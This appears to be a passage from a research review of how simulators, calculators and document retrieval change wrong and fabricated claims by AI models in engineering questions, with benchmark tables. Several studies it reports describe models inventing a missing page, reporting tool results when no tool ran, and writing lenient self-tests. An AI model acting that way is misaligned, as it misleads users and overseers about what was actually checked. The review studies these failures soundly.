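A program that can look up the relevant facts avoids these statistical problems. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes such a program, which uses a record of every search and document to score an agent's answer and the evidence behind it. Its rules specify what the agent must check and which evidence it may use. Software drafts the rules from an observed run, and a person corrects the draft.

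Flynt tested this on 96 questions about a simulated company. One question was whether an employee called Jamie had been involved in creating a wiki page on a certain date. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that no such page existed and gave a fluent explanation. The page did exist, and the log showed that the agent had never opened it. *GroundEval* scored the answer 0.000. Two model judges, Kimi K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, scored it 0.90 and 0.85.

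The judges saw only the question and the prose, so this example doesn't show that a program reads logs better than a model does. The example fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that a judge without the source misses errors. A program does, however, give the same score every time for the same log and rules.

In the beam example, a rule could require at least two runs with different meshes before the assistant may report a mesh-convergence check. The program would catch the invented check immediately. But the evaluation also needs a way to recognise that "the result is mesh-independent" makes the same claim. *GroundEval* largely avoids this difficulty by having the agent submit its answer in fixed fields, but a user's ordinary question would not produce an answer in that form.

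Flynt also notes that the program has access only to what the software around the agent records. If a developer had pasted the steel's yield strength into the assistant's instructions, the log of tool calls would not include it, and the program could mistake a supported figure for an unsupported one.

### When the model writes its own test

A program is not an independent check on a model's work if the same model wrote the program. *HALO* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on nanophotonics, the design of structures that control light at scales below a thousandth of a millimetre. Its benchmark, HALO-Bench, has 52 tasks. The model proposes a design, a simulator calculates the design's optical behaviour, and an evaluation script, which the model also writes, determines whether the design passes.

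A model that both designs a device and writes the test for it may misunderstand the task in the same way each time. If it reads "reflect red light" as "transmit red light", it can design the wrong device and then write a test that the device passes. A model that writes lenient tests would also score higher than an equally good model that writes strict ones.

As a precaution, Zhang and colleagues gave all the models the same objectives and metric requirements for each task. Once a model had written its script, it could not change the script during that run, so it could not lower the standard for passing after a failure. Optics experts checked the notes explaining each result against the objective and the numbers. Zhang and colleagues describe their results as comparisons of whole systems, not as measurements of design skill.

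These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it, because a script can be wrong from the start. The best combination of model and set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing its own simulation code, passed 79.8% of tasks on average across three categories. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 68.8% with the same set-up. Some of that gap could come from the tests, and each model attempted each task only once.

Another part of the study avoids the problem by using a fixed procedure to compare each model's initial design specification with a human-written one. All six models scored between 93% and 98%. Running one expert-written script on every model's final designs would similarly separate the quality of the designs from how lenient the tests are.

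### When the simulator is also the answer key

HALO-Bench has a second kind of dependence, because twenty of its tasks come from the researchers' own laboratory and have reference designs that the researchers had verified with the same simulation workflow or a compatible one. They caution that no one has built and measured these designs.

If an assistant uses the simulator that produced the answer key, its score measures agreement with that simulator, not with nature. The key therefore favours that assistant over one without the simulator. For example, if the elastic solver supplies the key for the overloaded beam, an assistant that copies the solver's 48 mm will be marked right. A model without tools that warns that the steel would yield and the beam would sink further will be marked wrong, even though its answer describes the real beam better.

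This is a fair way to score many tasks. An engineer who asks for a PHREEQC calculation wants to know what PHREEQC returns. Wang and colleagues designed *SimBench* to measure this skill, and they state the assumption that simulated results can stand in for real ones only where there is no gap between simulation and reality. The circularity becomes a problem when someone cites the score as evidence that the assistant's physics is right.

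The remedy is to take at least some of the answers from elsewhere:

- An independent code can expose programming errors and poor numerical settings. It won't expose an assumption that both codes share: two elastic solvers would agree on 48 mm.
- An analytic solution gives an exact check on simple cases. Beam theory, for example, exposed the error from Upadhyay and Reinhart's coarse mesh.
- A measurement tests the assumptions themselves, but it is expensive and has its own error.

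A benchmark doesn't need a measurement for every question. Even a few dozen would show whether answers that match the simulator also match reality.

### The case for open, expert-built benchmarks

Automatic scores can fail in ways that only an expert would notice. Norman and colleagues collected answers to 64 questions about medicine and voting procedures from experts and from GPT-3.5 Turbo, then ran automatic hallucination metrics on both sets. The physician's answers scored considerably worse than the model's.

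The metrics had penalised the physician for talking the way doctors normally talk to patients. He made many factual statements, mentioned several possible diagnoses and cited no sources. When the researchers pressed him for a source, he replied "med school". An engineer who writes "mild steel yields at about 250 MPa" without a reference would be penalised in the same way.

Norman and colleagues conclude that experts should help design a benchmark from the start instead of checking it at the end. They also want its questions, code and scores to be public, and developers to be able to run it repeatedly during their own work. They defend the cost by arguing that expert time is cheap compared with training a model, and that many teams can reuse the same expert answers for years. They expect companies to underinvest in such benchmarks because competitors would benefit too.

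The case study is small and used an old model, but it found a failure in the metrics, which a newer model would not fix. A harder problem for the proposal is that public questions can end up in training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. Simulation benchmarks can partly avoid this if experts publish the scoring rules and a program that generates new cases, such as beams with different dimensions, loads and supports. An independent code can then calculate the answers for each new test.

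## Does access to a simulator reduce wrong and fabricated claims?

Access to a simulator usually reduces wrong answers to questions that need a calculation, sometimes by a wide margin. There is much less evidence on fabricated claims. Most studies that run the same model with and without a tool score only the final answer, and an answer can be wrong without containing anything fabricated.

### Two hundred geochemistry questions

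PHREEQC-MCQ-200 tests models on water chemistry. Zhang and colleagues drew its 200 questions from 21 scenarios, such as a mineral dissolving in a particular solution. Each question has four plausible answers, and only one matches the value PHREEQC calculates.

With the simulator, a model has four tools for writing a file, reading a file, listing the files and running PHREEQC. It gets at most 24 steps per question and has to finish by saving the letter of its answer. A missing or unreadable letter counts as wrong.

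PHREEQC's report on a run can reach almost 850,000 characters, so Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of showing it to a model. One provides an outline of section headings and line numbers, and the model selects which sections to open. The other puts the report in the model's input, with the middle removed if the report is longer than 100,000 characters. They also tested each model without the simulator, both with an immediate answer and with step-by-step reasoning.

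| Model | No simulator, immediate answer | No simulator, step by step | Simulator, outline | Simulator, report in input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 38.0% | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 43.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 35.0% | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 35.0% | 54.0% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.5% | 40.5% | 23.5% | 47.0% |

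The simulator roughly doubled the accuracy of both Claude models. Step-by-step reasoning without it changed accuracy by at most 8 points in either direction.

The immediate answers are a weak baseline. GPT-5.4 wrote six tokens per question, enough for little more than a single letter, and its step-by-step answers averaged only about 280 tokens. But more tokens probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote about 26,000 per question, including its internal reasoning, and scored only 40.5%.

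The models without the simulator also lacked its data. PHREEQC takes its chemical constants from a database, and Zhang and colleagues supplied a version they had validated. Prompts for the models without the simulator averaged about 170 tokens, far too few to include the database. The gain therefore comes from both a program that solves the equations and the right constants to put into them.

### Why Gemini's accuracy fell

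Gemini 3 Flash scored 15 points lower with the outline than with an immediate answer. It opened parts of files nine times on a typical question and ran out of steps on 117 of the 200. When the report went straight into its input, it opened files only twice on a typical question and ran out of steps on 57. Counting its missing answers separately from its wrong ones gives a different picture of the simulator's effect:

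| Gemini 3 Flash | Right | Wrong | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator, immediate answer | 77 | 123 | 0 |
| Simulator, outline | 47 | 3 | 150 |
| Simulator, report in input | 94 | 8 | 98 |

Gemini's accuracy fell with the outline, but its wrong answers fell from 123 to 3. With 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, it would score −46 without the simulator and 44 with the outline.

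That comparison somewhat overstates the simulator's benefit. The questions Gemini finished were probably the easier ones, and the 150 without a usable answer include 32 that it answered in a form the grading program could not read. Running out of steps also doesn't show that Gemini recognised that information was missing. Still, a missing answer is less likely to mislead a user than a wrong letter, which looks the same as a right one.

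The other models also gave fewer wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6's count fell from 116 to about 33. GPT-5.1's fell from 122 to about 75, and it gave no usable answer to another 17 questions.

### What went wrong when the simulator ran

A geochemistry expert reviewed the 55 errors GPT-5.4 made with the outline. In 33 of them, the model had confidently written an input that described the wrong problem. In another 12, the right value was in the output but the model did not use it. Only 3 errors came from failed simulations, so error messages would have exposed very few of these mistakes.

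An earlier review of GPT-5.2 found errors closer to fabrication. Some questions involved reactions that take time, for which PHREEQC's database contains rate laws. The model often failed to recognise them, and sometimes wrote a "nonsensical rate law" instead. A simulation with an invented rate law can still run and return a precise number. If the assistant reports that number accurately, a judge who compares the answer with the simulation output will find no error.

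The results also depend on the software around the model. On a sample of 50 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80% with Zhang and colleagues' program and the outline, but 60% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. GPT-5.4 scored higher in a coding agent, with 86% in OpenAI's Codex and 72% with their program. Part of GPT-5.4's gain may come from Codex running at a medium reasoning setting, since their program set none.

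### Do models lose answers they already knew?

Zhang and colleagues also compared the immediate answers with the simulator's results question by question. A question is "kept" if the model got it right both times, "gained" if only the simulator run was right, and "lost" if only the immediate answer was right. Retention is the share of the originally correct answers that the model kept. With the outline, the counts were:

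| Model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Retention | Accuracy with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 | 97 | 14 | 83.3% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 104 | 10 | 86.5% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 110 | 19 | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 77 | 24 | 56.4% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46 | 62 | 32 | 59.0% | 54.0% |

They interpret the losses as damage, writing that for the weaker GPT models, tool use is "converting capability the model already had into errors". GPT-5.1 did lose 32 of the 78 questions it had first answered correctly. But with four options, random guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right, so some of those 32 may have been lucky guesses.

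Zhang and colleagues do not estimate how many of the original successes were luck, but their counts allow a rough calculation. Suppose a model knows the answers to $K$ questions and guesses the other $200 - K$, getting 25% of those right. GPT-5.4 got 54 right, so

$$K + 0.25\,(200 - K) = 54$$

This gives a $K$ of about 5. The other 49 correct answers were luck.

Suppose the simulator never makes GPT-5.4 miss a question it could already answer without guessing. The model got 145 questions right with the simulator. If 5 of those were questions it could already answer, it got 140 of the other 195 right, or 72%. A lucky guess on a question doesn't make the model more likely to succeed on it with the simulator, so it should miss 28% of the 49 questions it had guessed correctly. That is about 14 losses even under this assumption, compared with the actual 19.

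The same calculation for all five models gives:

| Model | Right without simulator | Estimated lucky guesses | Losses predicted from luck alone | Actual losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84 | 39 | 8 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 42 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 49 | 14 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 48 | 23 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78 | 41 | 23 | 32 |
| Total | 345 | 218 | 76 | 99 |

Chance alone would account for about three quarters of the losses. This estimate assumes a 25% guessing rate, which the models' choice of letters supports. GPT-5.4 answered B 109 times, although B was the correct answer only 47 times. Picking letters at random in GPT-5.4's proportions would give about 48 correct answers, only 6 fewer than the model got, and answering A every time would give 63.

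The remaining 23 losses are probably too many to be chance, but they don't show that the models forgot anything. Simulator runs can fail for many reasons, even on a question whose answer the model knew. If runs failed equally often on known and unknown questions, retention would equal accuracy with the simulator, and the five models together would lose about 102 answers. They actually lost 99, and retention is within 5 points of accuracy with the simulator for every model except GPT-5.4. The models seem to have relied on their runs whether or not they could have answered from memory.

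A loss in one run may also disappear in the next. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 with the outline four times, and on 118 of the 200 questions it was right in some runs and wrong in others.

### Checking a draft against the simulator

PHREEQC-MCQ-200 measures whether a model picks the right letter. SimulRAG deals with answers in prose, which makes it more relevant to fabrication. Xu and colleagues, who first posted the work in 2025, tested it on three sets of questions:

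- 1,000 questions about local temperature, with a fast approximation of large climate models as the simulator
- 1,000 questions about influenza seasons in the United States, with a similar approximation of an epidemic model
- 200 questions about city traffic, with the traffic simulator SUMO

One climate question asks how much the Russian city of Syktyvkar will warm between 2006 and 2040 if emissions of two greenhouse gases rise by given percentages, and whether the change is negligible, modest or significant. The reference answer is 0.29 °C, which is modest under the thresholds in the question.

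Most simulation-grounded assistants run the simulator and then write. SimulRAG writes first:

1. The language model drafts five answers without the simulator.
2. It splits them into atomic claims and merges the duplicates.
3. The system gives each claim a confidence score, based on how widely the drafts support it.
4. GPT-4o reads the simulator's handbook and decides whether the simulator could test each claim.
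5. The language model chooses the simulator's settings from the question, and the system runs it.
6. For each uncertain claim that the simulator can test, the model keeps the claim if the output agrees and rewrites it if the output contradicts it.
7. The system drops any claims that still have low confidence, and the model writes the final answer from the rest.

The confidence score comes from a graph. Every draft and every claim is a node, and a link joins each claim to the drafts that support it. If the graph is in one piece, the confidence of claim $c$ is

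$$\text{conf}(c) = \frac{|V| - 1}{\sum_{u} d(c, u)}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of nodes and $d(c,u)$ is the number of links on the shortest path from $c$ to node $u$. Suppose five drafts yield ten distinct claims, for 15 nodes in total. A claim that appears in all five drafts is one link from each draft and two from each of the other nine claims, so its confidence is 14/23, or 0.61. A claim that appears in only one draft, alongside five of the others, scores 14/39, or 0.36. Xu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4, so the system would try to check only the second claim.

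This saves work, but it treats agreement between drafts as evidence of truth. If a model made the same mistake in all five drafts, such as stating that doubling a beam's length doubles its deflection, the false claim would get a confidence of 0.61 and the system would never check it.

The simulator also can't test every claim. GPT-4o set aside 34.5% of the climate claims, 41% of the influenza claims and 50.4% of the traffic claims as outside the simulator's scope. These claims stay in the answer only if enough drafts repeat them. Some of the improvement in accuracy may therefore come from deleting doubtful claims, which doesn't require a simulator.

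### What SimulRAG gained, and over what

Xu and colleagues score answers for factuality and for informativeness, which they define as the number of unique true claims. They count a claim as true only if it is also relevant to the question, so a correct but irrelevant claim lowers factuality just as a false one does.

SimulRAG scored 30.4% higher on informativeness and 16.3% higher on factuality than the best alternative, averaged over the three subjects and two language models, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The alternatives were standard retrieval methods adapted to use simulator output instead of documents. One gave the model the output before it wrote its answer, and the other had the model revise its whole answer afterwards. Both alternatives had access to the simulator, so these gains measure the benefit of how SimulRAG uses it rather than the benefit of having a simulator at all.

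A separate test varied how many claims the system checked. It used F1, which combines precision and recall:

| Share of claims checked | Average gain in F1 over no simulator |
|---|---|
| 15% | 5.2 points |
| 25% | 8.5 points |
| 45% | 14.1 points |

Checking the remaining 55% of claims added only 2.2 points more.

This is better evidence that the simulator itself helps, since the gain grew as the system used it on more claims. We can't tell from an F1 score alone whether the system removed false claims or kept more true ones, but Xu and colleagues also report precision, presumably the share of retained claims that are true. For GPT-4o on the influenza questions, precision rose from 64% when the system checked 15% of claims to 81% when it checked 45%. When it picked the 45% at random, precision was 66%. On the traffic questions, GPT-4o's precision rose only from 81% to 83%.

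Xu and colleagues generated the reference answers from the same simulators, so the answer key favours the simulator. They also instruct the model, in the prompt, to assume that the simulator's output is completely accurate. The gains therefore show closer agreement with the simulator, not necessarily with the real climate.

### A connected simulator does not prevent false claims

An appendix compares SimulRAG with ReAct, a common design in which a model reasons and calls tools before it answers. In this test, ReAct used the same simulator. One version wrote a short answer, and the other had instructions to make more claims. The table shows the average number of true claims per answer, followed by the number of false or irrelevant ones, which follows from the published factuality and informativeness:

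| Questions | Model | Short ReAct | Long ReAct | SimulRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | GPT-4o | 4.8 true, 0.1 not | 9.0 true, 13.9 not | 9.6 true, 1.6 not |
| Climate | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.8 true, 1.2 not | 11.2 true, 10.1 not | 10.8 true, 1.5 not |
| Influenza | GPT-4o | 6.5 true, 2.0 not | 14.7 true, 11.6 not | 18.7 true, 2.0 not |
| Influenza | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 true, 2.8 not | 13.9 true, 15.3 not | 18.5 true, 1.8 not |
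| Traffic | GPT-4o | 6.6 true, 0.8 not | 15.4 true, 4.9 not | 14.3 true, 1.4 not |
| Traffic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.2 true, 1.0 not | 18.1 true, 10.8 not | 18.8 true, 1.1 not |

Long ReAct made between 5 and 15 false or irrelevant claims per answer even though it had the simulator's output. Much of this may be padding, because a model that has to make more claims will soon run out of relevant ones. Reference answers on climate average only 3.6 claims. Still, asking for longer answers added far more false or irrelevant claims than the simulator could prevent.

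Which of the other two designs is better depends on the measure. On the climate questions, GPT-4o with short ReAct made about one false or irrelevant claim in every seven answers, so most of its answers would be free of them. SimulRAG made 1.6 per answer, so it would have a much lower hallucination-free rate, but it also made twice as many true claims. Short ReAct's advantage on false claims was much smaller on the traffic questions, and SimulRAG did as well or better on the influenza questions.

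These figures depend on who labelled the claims. A language model labelled the claims related to the simulator, and PhD students labelled the rest. Two experts audited the model's labels on 30 questions per subject and agreed with 95.8% of them. If about 10% of the audited claims were false, as in SimulRAG's answers here, kappa would be roughly 0.77, which is still good agreement.

Xu and colleagues also looked for errors in about 21,000 claims and found 165, or 0.78%. These appear to be mistakes the system made while checking claims. The 0.78% can't be the share of false claims in the answers, since even SimulRAG's factuality was at most about 94%. In about 70% of the 165 errors, the model had the right output but misread a number or its context when it rewrote the claim. Another 25% were misjudgements about what the simulator could test, and the last 5% were failures to choose the simulator's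 settings.

### What a calculator adds

A simulator combines calculation with a model of the physics. Xu and colleagues (a different team from SimulRAG's) used PHYSELITE, a set of 11,586 Olympiad-level physics problems, to test the effect of calculation alone. They gave two AI models a Python interpreter with standard packages for algebra and numerical work. The AI models had to supply the equations for the interpreter to solve.

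They used 400 of the problems, in both Chinese and English, and allowed up to three interpreter calls per problem. The no-tool baseline used the same problems and grading. They excluded the judge from the same model family as the tested model to avoid bias in its favour.

| Model | Problems on which it used Python | Gain in correct final answers | Gain in step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 15.0 points | 9.3 points |
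| GPT-4o | 44% | 3.5 points | 1.0 point |

GPT-4o used Python less, but that explains only part of the difference. If Python helped only on the problems where the models called it, the gain on those problems was about 8 points for GPT-4o and 15 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The step score, which rates the derivation from 0 to 100, rose less than the share of correct answers, which is consistent with the tool mostly correcting calculations. Xu and colleagues had also classified 100 of Claude Opus 4.6's wrong answers without tools. Algebra caused 18 and arithmetic 6, while 64 came from misreading the problem or diagram, or from misapplying a physical law. The model got about 72% of the full benchmark wrong, so correcting every algebra and arithmetic error would add about 17 points, close to the 15.0 it gained with the tool. The comparison is rough because the 400 problems included more numerical and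 equation answers than the full set, and a calculator is more useful for those.

This test measures whether answers and steps are correct. A derivation can score higher on both and still contain an invented reference or a claim that a check was done when it wasn't.

### Newer models and stronger baselines

Some newer models do much better without tools than older models did, which leaves less for the tools to add. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) gave models access to SageMath, a program for algebra and other mathematics. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 66.2% of the problems without it and 73.7% with it. This 7.5-point gain is far below the 41.5 points that Claude Opus 4.6 gained with PHREEQC, but the subjects are too different to attribute the gap to the newer model.

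*PHYRD* (2026) reports a similar pattern within one set of 43 theoretical physics problems. With tools, the number of complete solutions rose only from 32 to 34 for the GPT model, but from 24 to 33 for DeepSeek and from 8 to 17 for Qwen. The runs with and without tools also differed in how the models interacted with the task and how much computation they could use, so tools may not explain the whole gain.

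GLM, the fifth model, produced 14 complete solutions when it worked alone and 13 with tools. With tools, it gave final answers to all six problems it had previously left without one, but its partly correct answers rose from 20 to 28. A developer who counted only missing answers would therefore see an improvement, even though the number of complete solutions did not increase.

The amount of reasoning in the baseline can matter more for newer models than it did on PHREEQC-MCQ-200. *ToolGate* (2026) describes a method for building questions that models can answer only with FEniCSx, a program for simulating solids, fluids and other physical systems. The method first removes questions that models can answer without the program. With no tools, GPT-5.5 solved 49 of the 256 remaining candidates when reasoning was off and 121 at its medium reasoning setting. Using the first figure as the baseline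 would therefore credit FEniCSx with what reasoning alone could do.

With FEniCSx, GPT-5.5 solved 130 of 135 questions that the researchers had selected because it failed them without tools. This shows that the model can operate the solver well, but not how much the solver would help on ordinary questions, because the selection set its score without tools to zero.

### Fewer wrong answers, but fewer inventions?

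None of these comparisons counts fabricated claims separately. A letter chosen on a multiple-choice test can be wrong, but it contains no invented number or source. SimulRAG scores claims in prose, but its factuality measure groups invented figures, misread outputs and irrelevant remarks together. No published study appears to count how many claims the same model invents with and without a simulator.

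A simulator could even increase the number of fabricated claims, because it encourages more specific answers. In the crystallization study, *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models*, GPT-4o's answers without the simulator were full of vague expressions. An answer that quotes ten numbers and describes three simulation runs contains many more claims that could be fabricated than a vague answer does.

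With tools, an assistant can also fabricate the result of a tool call. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports the share of wrong answers from 13 models that were given confidently although no tool call had succeeded. The share ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model, and was 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These are shares of wrong answers, so the rate among all answers would be lower. The study has no condition without tools, so it can't show whether tools increased or reduced fabrication overall.

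Much of this fabrication came from the software around the models. No tool ran in 469 of the commercial models' wrong runs. In 462 of these, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same output. The program accepted the answer and ended the run before carrying out the request, so the user received the model's prediction instead of a simulation result.

A different interface can make such failures rarer. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of its runs with that program, but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls.

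## Does retrieving documents reduce fabricated claims?

Retrieving documents reduces false and invented statements when the documents contain the answer and the model doesn't already know it. Otherwise the benefit shrinks or disappears, and poor passages can add errors. As in research on simulators, most studies score whole answers, and few count invented statements separately.

As the beam example showed, documents can supply commands, material properties and design limits, but not a number that someone has to calculate for a new case.

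### The same model with and without documents

*AI Assistants to Enhance and Exploit the PETSc Knowledge Base* (2025) tests GPT-4o on PETSc, a library of solvers for the large systems of equations inside many simulations. In January 2025, PETSc's developers asked ChatGPT what "KSPBurb" does. They had made up the name to resemble those of real PETSc solvers, and ChatGPT described it as a version of a known method. When they repeated the question with the documentation attached, the model replied that no such function existed.

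The main test had 37 questions. Reviewers scored each answer from 0 to 4 without knowing how it had been produced. Compared with GPT-4o alone, retrieval raised 20 scores and lowered 3. The developers then added a reranker, a second model that sorts the retrieved passages by relevance and keeps the best. This version raised 25 scores over GPT-4o alone and lowered none. Every answer scored 3 or 4, the marks for clear and correct answers, so all 37 were free of hallucinations by the reviewers' standard. The other 12 scores did not change, so GPT-4o must have scored 3 or 4 on at least 12 questions without any documents.

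The scale also mixes fabricated claims with omissions. A score of 1 is supposed to mean that an answer contains incorrect statements, or hallucinations, but one answer received a 1 for recommending a roundabout method and leaving out the right solver.

A larger comparison found that the benefit depends on the model. Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, wrote 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers compress a fuel capsule until it fuses. Two research agents supplied evidence from the literature, and three language models graded the answers out of 100:

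| Model | No retrieval | With the URSA agent | With Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 34.7 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 64.5 |

Gemma 4 improved because it made fewer critical physics errors. GPT-5.4's gain was too small to be statistically significant, probably because its training already covered most of what was in the literature. GPT-5.4 was also one of the three judges, which might have raised its own scores but should have less effect on the comparison with and without retrieval. The scores combine correct values, derivations and explanations, so they do not measure how many statements either model invented.

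The semiconductor results of Wang and colleagues fit this pattern: retrieval helped Llama 3.1 8B but made TcadGPT, its specially trained version, less accurate.

In mechanical engineering, *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports FActScore results of 55.9 for a model that checks its own draft, 60.8 for retrieval alone and 71.4 for both. Retrieval and self-checking seem to correct partly different errors. However, the comparison doesn't include the plain model, so it doesn't measure how much retrieval improves on it.

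The largest reductions occur on questions with short answers that are almost certain to be in the documents. In the canary study by do Rosario and colleagues, wrong answers fell from about 56% without retrieval to between 2% and 3% with it.

### Five ways to search one facility's records

The assistant at the Advanced Photon Source uses logbooks, technical reports, maintenance requests and chat messages to answer staff questions. Sainju and colleagues compared five versions of it on 50 questions, one of which had no answer in the records. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers in every version, and Claude models judged them.

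The evaluation has six layers: the quality of the search, recall of the required points, support for each claim, word overlap, measures specific to the facility, and statistical tests of the differences. The third layer gives the "hallucination rate", which is the share of claims, true or false, that the retrieved passages do not support.

| Version | Vital points recalled | Claims without support |
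|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 63.8% | 11.2% |
| Keyword search and search by meaning | 65.5% | 9.4% |
| The same, with a loop that searches again if a draft looks weak | 66.1% | 7.9% |
| Both searches and a graph of linked faults, parts and repairs | 69.1% | 11.3% |
| Full system, with both searches, the graph and the loop | 70.3% | 8.7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The loop appears to reduce unsupported claims and the graph appears to help recall, but 50 questions are too few to confirm either. The unsupported claims also tended to come from the same questions, and all five versions failed on two questions about troubleshooting.

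Every version in the evaluation, even the simplest, searches the records, so the evaluation can compare search methods but can't show how many fabricated claims retrieval prevents. Without retrieval, GPT-5.4 would presumably recall very few vital points, since the facility's logbooks are private. It is much harder to guess whether it would invent answers or decline to give them. Sainju and colleagues couldn't simply have added a version without retrieval to the table, because their hallucination measure checks claims against retrieved passages. A model with no passages can score misleadingly well or badly, depending on the judge's rule.

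The questions also favour retrieval. A language model wrote them from documents in the collection, and Sainju and colleagues kept a question only if a search could find its source. Staff will sometimes ask about things the search can't find.

### What happens when the search fails

A smaller test comes closer to showing what good passages contribute. On 19 questions, chosen to include many of the harder ones, Sainju and colleagues changed one part of the full system at a time:

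| Version | Vital points recalled | Claims without support |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 64.5% | 7.7% |
| Without a check of the draft by a second model | 64.9% | 11.4% |
| With an older scoring method instead of the reranker | 31.8% | 30.0% |

The older scoring method produced no usable ranking on 63% of the questions, so GPT-5.4 often had to write from poor passages. The share of unsupported claims almost quadrupled, though the model could have declined to answer or written less. The drop in recall is statistically well supported, but the study gives no margin of error for the rise in unsupported claims.

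Sainju and colleagues also gave the full system's passages to ten different models. Recall varied only from 58.1% to 70.3%, while the rate of unsupported claims ranged from 5.6% to 30.6%. Gemma 4, which anyone can download, had the lowest rate, with a recall of 62.3%. Sainju and colleagues conclude that recall depends mostly on retrieval and faithfulness mostly on the model. This fairly summarizes the ten-model test, but the failed reranker shows that bad retrieval can reduce faithfulness as much as a poor choice of model.

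### Why a closed list is easier to police

Checking prose against passages requires a judge, but a program can do the checking if the assistant may only choose from a fixed list. *Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation* (2026) tests the fixed-list case on Online-CADCOM, a website that recommends engineering software from an inventory of 82 tools. It counts any recommended tool outside the inventory as a hallucination.

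The study made 6,912 calls to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and switched three measures on and off. The first added database records about relevant tools to the prompt. The second added the list of 82 names and an instruction to use no others. The third required an answer in JSON, a format that puts each item in a named field, such as "toolName". The table shows the share of recommended names outside the inventory, averaged over one standard model from each company:

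| Measures in use | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| JSON only | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| Records only | 22.1% | 19.1% |
| List only | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| Records and list | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| All three | 6.8% | 7.5% |

Across all twelve models and settings, including those with extended reasoning, the rate was 59–74% with no measures and 3.3–14.9% with all three. The plain list of names reduced the rate more than the detailed records did, even though the records also contained names.

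JSON on its own made the rate worse for every model. The study attributes this to pressure to fill compulsory fields. In prose, a model can describe a type of tool without naming one, but a "toolName" field needs a name, and without the inventory the model has to take one from its training. The study did not test this explanation by allowing empty fields.

Part of the rise may come from how the program counts names. It reads them directly from JSON fields but searches for them in prose. In a check of 50 answers, it missed 27 names in the 25 prose answers and one in the 25 JSON answers, so the rate for prose is probably too low. It also counted labels such as "Practical Tips" as tools when they appeared in a name field. These problems are unlikely to explain all of GPT-5.2's increase from 60.3% to 85.4%.

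Very few of these hallucinations seem to be fabricated claims. The study classified the 197 most frequent names outside the inventory, which made up about three quarters of all such mentions. Real products, such as the circuit simulator LTspice, accounted for 59.3% of the classified mentions, near-misses of inventory names for 22.6%, and vague labels for 18.0%. None was an invented product. But invented names would probably be among the rarer, unclassified ones, because a model is less likely to make up the same name repeatedly. The large reduction therefore mainly shows that models can keep to the names in the inventory.

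Even with all three measures, about half of the answers still contained at least one name from outside the inventory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed 19 tools per answer and got 13.3% of them wrong. As a result, 91.7% of its answers had at least one error, close to the 93% expected if errors were independent.

A simulator's commands, material models and boundary conditions also form closed lists, so the same kind of program could reject an invented command before the simulator runs. It could not check whether a valid command suits the problem.

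### Answers that combine several documents

Research groups with unpublished data often want a model they can run on their own computers. *AquiLLM* (Boscoe, Saikrishnan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an assistant built on such a model with five astronomers from one research group. The assistant used a modified version of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), and 31 documents about the group's work.

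Each astronomer asked the assistant ten questions up to three times and rated the answers for faithfulness from 1 to 5. The 140 ratings averaged 3.80, and 17.9% of them were 1 or 2. Four questions that asked for a stated fact averaged 4.17, while three that asked for a comparison averaged 2.97. One astronomer wrote that "when asked to reason across papers it fell apart."

In one comparison, the assistant reported that one model's bias was 2.4 times another's, but the source supported a factor of 1.2. In another answer, it said it could not find how a certain brightness measure was calculated, then gave an explanation that was not in the documents.

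The study didn't compare the system with another system or with a version without documents, so it shows how faithful the answers were but not what retrieval contributed. The astronomers each rated only their own answers, on a scale that didn't define each number, so a low rating could reflect a bad answer or a strict astronomer. Still, every astronomer answered both types of question, so strictness alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 1.2 points.

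Engineering users often need to compare one product's data sheet with another's. Two retrieved passages can both be correct and relevant without either stating how the products differ, so the model has to work out the difference itself.

### Errors that retrieval introduces

A search can miss the one passage that matters. For one question about PETSc, plain retrieval missed the paragraph on the "-info" option, and GPT-4o invented a different option. Retrieval with a reranker found the paragraph. *SoK* (2026), a review of retrieval systems, cites hallucination rates of up to 33% for commercial legal research tools. The causes it lists include passages that are on topic but lack the necessary fact, and documents that contradict each other. When an assistant searches repeatedly, an invented claim in one draft can also shape the next search.

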